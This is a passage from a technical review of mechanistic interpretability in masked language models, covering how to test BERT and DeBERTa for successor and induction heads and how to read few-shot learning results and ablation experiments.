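Here $T$ is the whole output layer, $z$ is BERT's final vector at the mask in a neutral sentence such as "The word is MASK", and $o_h(t)$ is the head's output for item $t$, rescaled by the LayerNorm factors from that sentence. The token biases cancel in the subtraction, so they don't favor common words. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" has the largest $\Delta$ of all the days. Averaging over several neutral sentences would make the result depend less on the choice of $z$.

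This test measures only the head's direct effect on the output, and in BERT the later MLPs may matter a great deal. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) split BERT's final vectors into the contributions of its parts and used BERT's output layer to predict masked words from them. Accuracy was highest only when the MLPs' contribution was included. A second version of the test should therefore add $o_h(t)$ at the mask in the head's own layer and run the rest of the model normally. If "Tuesday" ranks first only in this version, later layers complete the step from one day to the next.

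The experimenter should also check the test items against the tokenizer, because BERT splits rare words and many long numbers into pieces. The uncased version lowercases all text, so the month "May" gets the same token as the verb "may", and "Sat" and "Sun" get the same tokens as "sat" and "sun". The cased version is a better choice for this test. RoBERTa has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space before it, so the experimenter should use the form that normally appears in the middle of a sentence.

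The usual check on a decoder replaces $T$ with GPT-2's own output step. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small should then score highly on number words.

### Neighbours on both sides

In "Monday, MASK, Wednesday", the answer is both the successor of Monday and the predecessor of Wednesday. A search for successor heads in an encoder should therefore also compute a predecessor score, the share of items for which the previous item gets the highest logit of any item in the series. The head in the invented table scores zero on this measure.

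No one seems to have reported predecessor heads, which would turn "Wednesday" into "Tuesday", in any model, so they are only a prediction. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three "countdown heads" in layer 18 of a language model, but these are different. The output of these heads grows as a sentence approaches a requested length. They track how much of the sentence is left, and nothing suggests that they also turn a word into its predecessor.

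An encoder might not need to know which side an item is on. Suppose it has one successor head and one predecessor head, and both attend from the mask to every visible day:

| Text | The successor head raises | The predecessor head raises |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, MASK | Tuesday | Sunday |
| MASK, Wednesday | Thursday | Tuesday |
| Monday, MASK, Wednesday | Tuesday and Thursday | Sunday and Tuesday |

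In the last row, both heads support "Tuesday", while only one supports "Sunday" and only one supports "Thursday". The model would therefore fill the gap correctly even though neither head distinguishes left from right. With only one visible day, two answers would have about equal support. This arrangement is more likely if BERT does much better with two neighbours than with one, and if its wrong answers with one neighbour are mostly a step in the wrong direction.

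The suppression that Ameisen and Batson saw would interfere with predicting "Tuesday", because a head that suppresses earlier days would lower the logit for "Tuesday" whenever it attended to "Wednesday". An encoder's successor head should therefore either attend only to items on the left or suppress earlier items less than a decoder's does.

A single head could also work in both directions if earlier layers have marked each item with the side the mask is on. The basic test would miss such a head because it uses the item on its own. To find one, the experimenter can run BERT on "Monday, MASK" and "MASK, Monday", take the vector at "Monday" just before the head's layer from each run, and apply the head's OV matrix to both vectors. A two-way head would promote "Tuesday" in the first case and "Sunday" in the second.

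The test should measure attention from the mask to the visible item. Previous-token and next-token scores don't measure this, because the tokens beside the mask in "Monday, MASK, Wednesday" are commas.

### What masked models know about order

BERT and RoBERTa clearly represent the order of small numbers. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, compared the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in every layer of six models. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together (the distance effect), when both are large (the size effect), and when the ratio of the larger to the smaller is low (the ratio effect). Shah and colleagues assumed that two numbers are harder to tell apart when their vectors are more similar, and tested whether similarity followed the same three patterns. These are the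 average $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Effect | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Size | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| Ratio | 0.831 | 0.736 | 0.709 |

The two encoders fit the human patterns at least as well as GPT-2 does. The distance figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each fit uses only eight points and each point is an average over all pairs at that distance. The distance effect also does not indicate direction. If 4 is equally similar to 3 and 5, similarity alone cannot show which comes next.

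Order can arise even in models without attention heads. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia arrange the months in a circle, because how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle survived even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The same circle in BERT would therefore not be evidence of a successor head.

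The circle of months shows how a successor head could work. If the months are 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock, an OV matrix that rotates the circle by 30 degrees turns each month into the next one. Rotating it the other way gives the previous month. Both rotations are equally easy for a head to learn, so the geometry gives no reason to expect successor heads more than predecessor heads.

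It also suggests a way to fill gaps without either kind of head. In "January, MASK, March", suppose a head attends equally to both months and copies their positions on the circle. The sum of the two vectors points towards February. If each month's vector has length one, the sum's dot product is $2\cos 30° \approx 1.73$ with February but only $1 + \cos 60° = 1.5$ with January or March, so the head would favour the right answer by copying alone.

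This works only if the head reads little besides the circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, and their theory predicts that the dot products of the full embeddings follow the same curve. Suppose the dot product is 1 for a month with itself, $c$ for months one step apart and $c^2$ for months two steps apart. If January and March are visible, February scores $2c$ and January scores $1 + c^2$. January's score is higher by $(1-c)^2$, so a head that copied the full embeddings would promote the visible months. Texts with only one visible month help rule out copying, because a copying head would promote that month rather than the next one.

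A repeating pattern in number embeddings doesn't mean that a simple formula can read off the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every ten numbers in the embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number appears in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, on the same text. A linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but stayed at chance on the LSTM's, although the LSTM's pattern was stronger. Researchers looking for mod-10 features in BERT should therefore train a probe, then edit the features and check whether a candidate head's output changes as expected.

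### From filling a series to finding a head

There seems to be no direct study of how well masked models fill gaps in ordered series. The nearest behavioural results, in *oLMpics* (2019), concern comparison. The larger RoBERTa filled a mask with "younger" or "older" to compare two people's ages, and was right 98% of the time without further training. When the ages were replaced by numbers that looked like years of birth, the model always answered "older". When sentences about years of birth contained numbers that looked like ages, the wording did not affect its answer. The model's ability to order numbers was therefore tied to the kinds of numbers that usually appear in such sentences.

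A behavioural test of succession should come before any search for heads. It should use the three layouts in the table of days above and compare the probability of the correct item with that of every other item in the series. Less familiar runs of numerals, such as "137, MASK, 139", are less likely to have been memorised by the model. Lists in random order are a useful control, because the model might favour "Tuesday" after "Monday" even when the days are in no particular order.

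BERT could pass this test by using successor and predecessor heads, by copying both neighbours as described above, or by relying on MLPs that have learned common sequences. If a head meets the earlier encoder definition, the remaining check is whether removing it hurts performance more on ordered series than on the control lists.

Ablation alone can misidentify successor heads. In the decoder OLMoE, Xu found that removing five heads that attended strongly to the current item lowered accuracy on ordered series by only 1.7 points, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 57.6 points. Xu chose the five heads by attention and did not test their OV circuits, so they may not have been successor heads. The previous-token heads matter for continuing a series in OLMoE, but the ablation doesn't show that they turn one item into the next.

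## In-context learning in masked models and what it says about heads

The tests so far look for heads directly, but what a model can do may also offer indirect evidence. Large masked models learn from examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues linked this kind of in-context learning to induction heads in decoders, so we might expect these masked models to have induction heads too. But no one seems to have examined which of their heads are responsible, and induction is only one possible explanation.

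Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities. One is predicting tokens better when more text is visible, which Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the token-loss difference. The other, few-shot learning, is doing a task better because the prompt contains worked examples of it. Catruna and Radoi also use the term, but they measure only the gain from repeated random tokens, which offer far fewer other clues than ordinary text or worked examples do.

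### Lower loss with more context

In *Exploring Induction Heads*, Chen and Yeh compared BERT's loss on short and long texts. In each of 50 trials, they took the first 50 and the first 500 tokens of a Wikipedia article, masked a random token in each, and recorded BERT's loss on it. The loss was 0.23 lower on average with 500 tokens. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, BERT typically gave the correct token about 1.26 times as much probability with 500 tokens as with 50.

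The two masks in a trial usually hide different tokens, so chance could explain much of this difference. The loss on a single token can be almost zero for a predictable "the" and 8 nats or more for a rare name. If the standard deviation of this loss were 2.5 nats, the average difference over 50 trials would have a standard error of 0.5 nats, more than twice the reported effect. Chen and Yeh plotted the 50 differences but gave no standard error.

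The comparison also changes other things besides the amount of context. The opening of an encyclopedia article is full of names and dates, which are hard to predict. A random mask falls within five tokens of an end of the text 20% of the time in a 50-token text and 2% of the time in a 500-token text. Near an end, BERT may lack immediate neighbours as well as distant context.

Even a reliable difference would not be evidence of induction. Suppose BERT must fill in "the MASK covered the village" in an article about a volcano. A longer extract that mentions ash and eruptions makes "lava" more likely than "snow", even if "lava" appears nowhere else in it. An induction head helps only if the extract contains a matching context, such as "the lava covered the road".

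A better experiment would mask the same token every time, keep the 50 tokens around it fixed, and change only the 450 tokens added to them:

| Added text | Same topic | Repeats the article's names and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the article | Yes | Often |
| Another article on the same topic | Yes | Seldom |
| An unrelated article | No | Seldom |

The difference in loss between the last two rows measures how much the topic helps. The difference between the first two gives a rough upper limit on how much copying helps. If induction is responsible for this second difference, it should come mainly from masked tokens that appear elsewhere in the article with the same neighbours, and ablating BERT's candidate induction heads should raise the loss on those tokens much more than on others.

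### Making DeBERTa generate text

The main evidence of few-shot learning in a masked model comes from *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024). Samuel tested DeBERTa, an encoder released about a month after OpenAI's decoder GPT-3, without changing its weights. He mainly compares the largest DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

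DeBERTa learned to fill gaps, so it needs a special procedure to continue a text. The obvious one is to add a mask at the end of the prompt, fill it, and repeat. But DeBERTa's input always ends with a separator token, and a single mask just before the separator looks like the end of a sentence. DeBERTa is then too likely to predict a full stop. Samuel therefore adds three masks and keeps only the prediction for the first one:

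| Step | Text before the separator | Prediction kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tower stands in MASK MASK MASK | central |
| 2 | The tower stands in central MASK MASK MASK | Paris |
| 3 | The tower stands in central Paris MASK MASK MASK | . |

Three masks suit DeBERTa because the longest gaps in its training were three tokens long. It scored 22.4 BLEU with two masks, 23.7 with three and 23.9 with four on German-to-English translation with one worked example. An older method, which repeatedly resamples tokens throughout the output, scored at most 2.6. Generation is slower than in a decoder because each new token can change the vectors at all positions, so DeBERTa must reprocess the whole text every time.

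For multiple-choice tasks, Samuel scores each candidate answer and picks the highest. A standard way to score an answer with a masked model is to mask its tokens one at a time and add up their log-probabilities. This favours long words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, because the visible pieces give away the hidden one. DeBERTa gave "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" a score of −2.1 and the far more common "super" a score of −9.6. Samuel's solution is to hide the next two tokens as well. For an answer $w_1 \dots w_k$ to a prompt $c$, the score is

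$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(w_i \mid c,\; w_1 \dots w_{i-1},\; \text{MASK MASK MASK},\; w_{i+3} \dots w_k)$$

On a task of choosing the right name to complete a news summary, this raised accuracy from 80.9% to 87.1%. Scoring strictly from left to right gave 77.2%.

### How much the examples add

Samuel used GPT-3's prompts for every task except translation, where they produced no meaningful output from DeBERTa. The tasks fall into four groups, one of which is SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. The few-shot prompts contained 4 to 96 examples, depending on the task.

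| Tasks | Model | No examples | One example | Several examples | Gain from none to several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | DeBERTa | 65.4 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 4.2 |
| SuperGLUE | GPT-3 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 4.1 |
| Text completion | DeBERTa | 70.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 5.2 |
| Text completion | GPT-3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 | −0.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | DeBERTa | 1.3 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-3 | 3.2 | 18.8 | 24.9 | 21.7 |
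| Question answering | DeBERTa | 31.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 4.9 |
| Question answering | GPT-3 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 5.9 |

Two of GPT-3's averages for text completion seem to be misprints. Its four individual scores average 65.9 without examples and 66.8 with several, which makes the gain about 0.8 points instead of −0.7.

DeBERTa is better than GPT-3 at SuperGLUE and text completion, but worse at translation and question answering. Its lead on SuperGLUE is 9.5 points without examples and 9.6 points with several, so the examples helped both models about equally. They raised DeBERTa's score by only 4.2 points, to 69.6, so that score is mostly evidence of what DeBERTa can do from the wording of the task rather than of few-shot learning.

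Training DeBERTa also took about 3.3 times as much computation as training this version of GPT-3. DeBERTa's training text was smaller, cleaner and in English, which Samuel suggests partly explains its poor translation.

The gains are uneven within each group. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, examples raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 78.9% to 90.4%. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.2%. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, both models stayed close to chance.

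About two thirds of DeBERTa's gain in question answering comes from the three tasks, out of seven, that require the exact wording of the reference answer. On one of these, the quiz dataset TriviaQA, its score rose from 6.9% to 17.9%. The examples were randomly chosen questions about other subjects, which rarely contain the answer, so DeBERTa must usually have known it already. The examples probably helped by showing what an answer should look like, such as "Paris" instead of a full sentence. Samuel also notes that examples matter most on these tasks because the style of the answer counts.

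A single example had a similar effect on translation. Without one, the prompt contains only the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate. One example raised DeBERTa's average by 12.5 BLEU, and using 16 examples instead of one added only 1.2 more. One example can show the model that a translation should come next, though it can't teach the model German.

In a separate SuperGLUE test with the same number of examples for every task, DeBERTa improved fastest between zero and four examples and got worse after eight. Samuel attributes the decline mainly to prompts longer than 512 tokens, the maximum length in DeBERTa's training.

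### Retrieving a hidden number

Of these experiments, Samuel's number-retrieval test comes closest to testing induction, because the answer has to come from the prompt. Samuel hid a random six-digit number in a long series of essays and asked the model for it. The output could only be a six-digit number, so a random guess would be right once in 900,000 tries.

DeBERTa found numbers in texts well over 512 tokens long. OPT, an open replication of GPT-3, failed abruptly on texts longer than those it was trained on. Samuel attributes the difference to how the models represent position, since DeBERTa uses relative distances and OPT gives each position its own embedding. The result is therefore more about handling long texts than about the difference between encoders and decoders.

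An induction head could do part of this task by matching the digits DeBERTa has already written to the same digits in the essays and copying what comes next. It is less clear how the model finds the first digits. A head could match the words that introduce the number, or it could attend to the only long number in the text. Adding a second six-digit number with a different introduction would distinguish these possibilities, because only the introductory words would then show which number to copy.

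### Results from other masked models

Earlier results with a smaller masked model were much weaker. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) gave RoBERTa-large 32 random examples in its prompt, without updating its weights. Eight of the 16 scores were higher than with no examples, and eight were lower. For example, accuracy on RTE rose from 51.3% to 60.4%, but accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 32.0% to 26.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that small models aren't expressive enough to learn this way. RoBERTa's 512-token limit may have contributed too, since 32 examples fit only if they average fewer than 16 tokens each. Most of the paper is about fine-tuning on examples, which changes the weights and so does not test in-context learning.

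Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, obtained strong few-shot translation from mT5. When asked for a whole translation at once, mT5 often produced only the beginning, so they added the first word of each attempt to the prompt and ran the model again. With two examples, this raised Russian-to-English translation from 5.6 to 26.9 BLEU. Over 182 language pairs, mT5, with about half as many parameters, matched the average of GPT-3 and another decoder. However, mT5 pairs a bidirectional encoder with a left-to-right decoder. Any induction heads behind this result could be in the decoder, so this is weak evidence about BERT or DeBERTa.

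Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained small models on 100 million words with different mixtures of masked and next-token prediction. They then gave each model 20 labelled film reviews and asked it to classify another as positive or negative. With a causal mask, models trained on only one objective scored below 51.8%, the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. Models trained on both objectives exceeded this baseline by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With bidirectional attention, the trend was similar but the scores were lower. Because the baseline is a fixed guess rather than the same model's score without examples, these results don't show how much the examples helped.

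Weller and colleagues' comparison controls for training data, but none of its prompts include examples. They used Samuel's three-mask method to test the Ettin encoders on ten generative tasks. The encoders averaged 48.2 against the decoders' 53.1 at 400 million parameters, and 50.7 against 59.0 at 1 billion. This suggests that DeBERTa's lead over GPT-3 on text completion came at least partly from differences in training. The scoring method may also matter, because Weller and colleagues describe filling in the first mask repeatedly from left to right, without the later words of an answer that Samuel's ranking method uses.

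Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, tested a different ability, answering questions without examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT on 20 million instruction examples, each with a single masked token as its answer. The resulting model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, scored 43.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. SmolLM2, a decoder of similar size, scored 35.8%. RoBERTa scored 33.1% after the same fine-tuning, and Clavié and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is ModernBERT's larger and more varied training data.

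The result shows that a masked model can learn to follow instructions when training updates its weights. Clavié and colleagues left few-shot learning to future work. If a later study finds induction heads in this model, fine-tuning could have created them, as with the search models.

### What an induction head could do with examples

Consider a prompt with three labelled descriptions of films and one to complete:

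"dull plot: bad; great cast: good; slow start: bad; clever ending: MASK"

The colon before the mask matches the three earlier colons, so an induction head that uses only this neighbour would attend to all three labels. If it attended to them equally, two thirds of its attention would go to "bad" and one third to "good", and it would favour the wrong answer. It would still favour both words over "funny" or "long", which would make the model more likely to answer in the right form.

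Induction could therefore improve a few-shot score even if the model hasn't learned how descriptions relate to labels. To assign the higher probability to "good", the model has to encode "clever ending" as more similar to "great cast" than to "dull plot", or represent the task in some other way, as function vector heads do in decoders.

Shuffling the labels among the examples can separate these effects. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without examples, 68% with shuffled labels and 75% with correct ones. Seeing the format and the possible labels would account for 8 points of the 15-point gain, and the pairing of descriptions with labels for the other 7. Samuel's experiments did not include shuffled labels, so it is unknown how DeBERTa's gain divides between the two.

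Label words also carry information of their own. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, it reached 92.7% accuracy with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, but 83.2% with the two words swapped. RoBERTa clearly associated these words with sentiment before fine-tuning. If the label words were arbitrary, such as "blue" and "green", a model would have to learn from the prompt which label means what.

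Samuel's method also gives an encoder's induction heads less useful context to the right of the mask than usual. When DeBERTa generates text, two more masks and the separator follow the mask it is filling, so only the left neighbours are useful. When it ranks answers, the nearest visible token on the right is at least three places away. Catruna and Radoi's small models used only about two tokens on each side of the mask, though larger models may use more. Few-shot performance could therefore be poor even in a model with strong two-sided induction heads.

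Model size is another reason not to infer these heads from in-context learning. The smallest DeBERTa, at 0.1 billion parameters, is about as large as the 12-layer BERT. With one example, it scored 0.1 BLEU on translation, against 11.2 for the 0.9-billion version. Yet Catruna and Radoi found induction heads in masked models with only two layers and no MLPs. A masked model can therefore have induction heads even when it is much too small to do well on Samuel's tasks.

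### Decoder studies disagree too

Few-shot learning is uncertain evidence for induction heads even in decoders, where researchers have run the ablations. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from larger decoders did little more damage than removing random heads, as long as they kept the top function vector heads.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found a larger role for induction heads. In decoders with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed few-shot learning more than removing the same number of random heads. They also cite Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing a small share of induction heads reduced few-shot gains on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

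These results may be compatible. Before they spared the function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. But the top function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, so a set of heads chosen for high induction scores can easily include some of them.

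Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen induction by adding short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text. This reliably made induction heads more active, but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or naming the next item, and its performance depended most on its induction heads. More induction activity therefore does not show that a model relies more on induction, so a high induction score in DeBERTa would not settle whether it relies on induction.

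Some induction heads may also turn into function vector heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. Induction might help a model develop few-shot learning but no longer be needed for it once the model is trained. The Ettin encoders' saved checkpoints would allow a similar study in masked models.

### An ablation to settle the question in DeBERTa

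The decisive experiment is to remove DeBERTa's induction heads, keep its function vector heads, and check whether in-context examples still help. Samuel's released copy of the model is the best to use because it fixes several bugs in the original code, including a broken part of the output layer. The 1.5-billion-parameter version has 48 layers of 24 heads, or 1,152 heads, so the top 2% would be 23.

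The experimenter would first score every head on repeated random tokens, recording both its attention to the aligned token and its copying. Half the trials should use Samuel's layout, which puts two more masks and the separator after the target, because DeBERTa generates answers in that layout.

The next step is to find the function vector heads. For each task, the experimenter averages a head's output at the first mask over many prompts with correct labels. Inserting this average $\bar{a}_h$ into a prompt $\tilde{x}$ with shuffled labels shows whether the head carries information about the task:

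$$\text{FV}_h = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a_h = \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer. This is Yin and Steinhardt's measure, taken at the mask instead of at the last token of the prompt. They chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested the ablations on another, which is a sensible precaution here too.

The main ablation replaces the outputs of the top induction heads with their averages over all the tasks, skipping any head that is also in the top 2% for function vectors. A second run swaps the roles of the two kinds of head, and a third ablates random heads from the same layers. Yin and Steinhardt varied the share of heads they ablated from 1% to 20%. A range is useful in DeBERTa because backup heads may hide the effect of a small ablation. Catruna and Radoi's three-layer models also had a weaker group of induction-like heads in the last layer, some of which read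 the output of earlier induction heads. A 48-layer model could have several such groups.

Removing previous-token heads instead would be less informative. This version of DeBERTa has a small convolution beside its first layer that mixes each token's vector with those of its immediate neighbours. Later heads may get their neighbour information from this convolution rather than from previous-token heads.

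The outcome to compare is the gain from examples, not the few-shot score, because an ablation can damage the model in general. These invented accuracies show the difference:

| Condition | No examples | Several examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Ablation that stops few-shot learning | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| Ablation that causes only general damage | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

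SuperGLUE is a poor choice for this test because the examples add only 4.2 points on average and some of its tasks have few questions. An accuracy of 70% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 evaluation tasks, with 100 prompts each, would together reduce the standard error to about 1 point. Arbitrary label words would also help, because DeBERTa would need the examples to do the tasks.

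Each ablation should also include a test on repeated random tokens to check that it removed the right heads. If the gain from repetition disappears but the gain from examples remains, DeBERTa has induction heads but does not need them for few-shot learning. If both gains disappear, while removing random heads affects neither, few-shot learning in DeBERTa depends on induction heads. If neither gain falls, either the search has missed the important heads or other heads have taken over their function, and the experiment doesn't yet show whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads.
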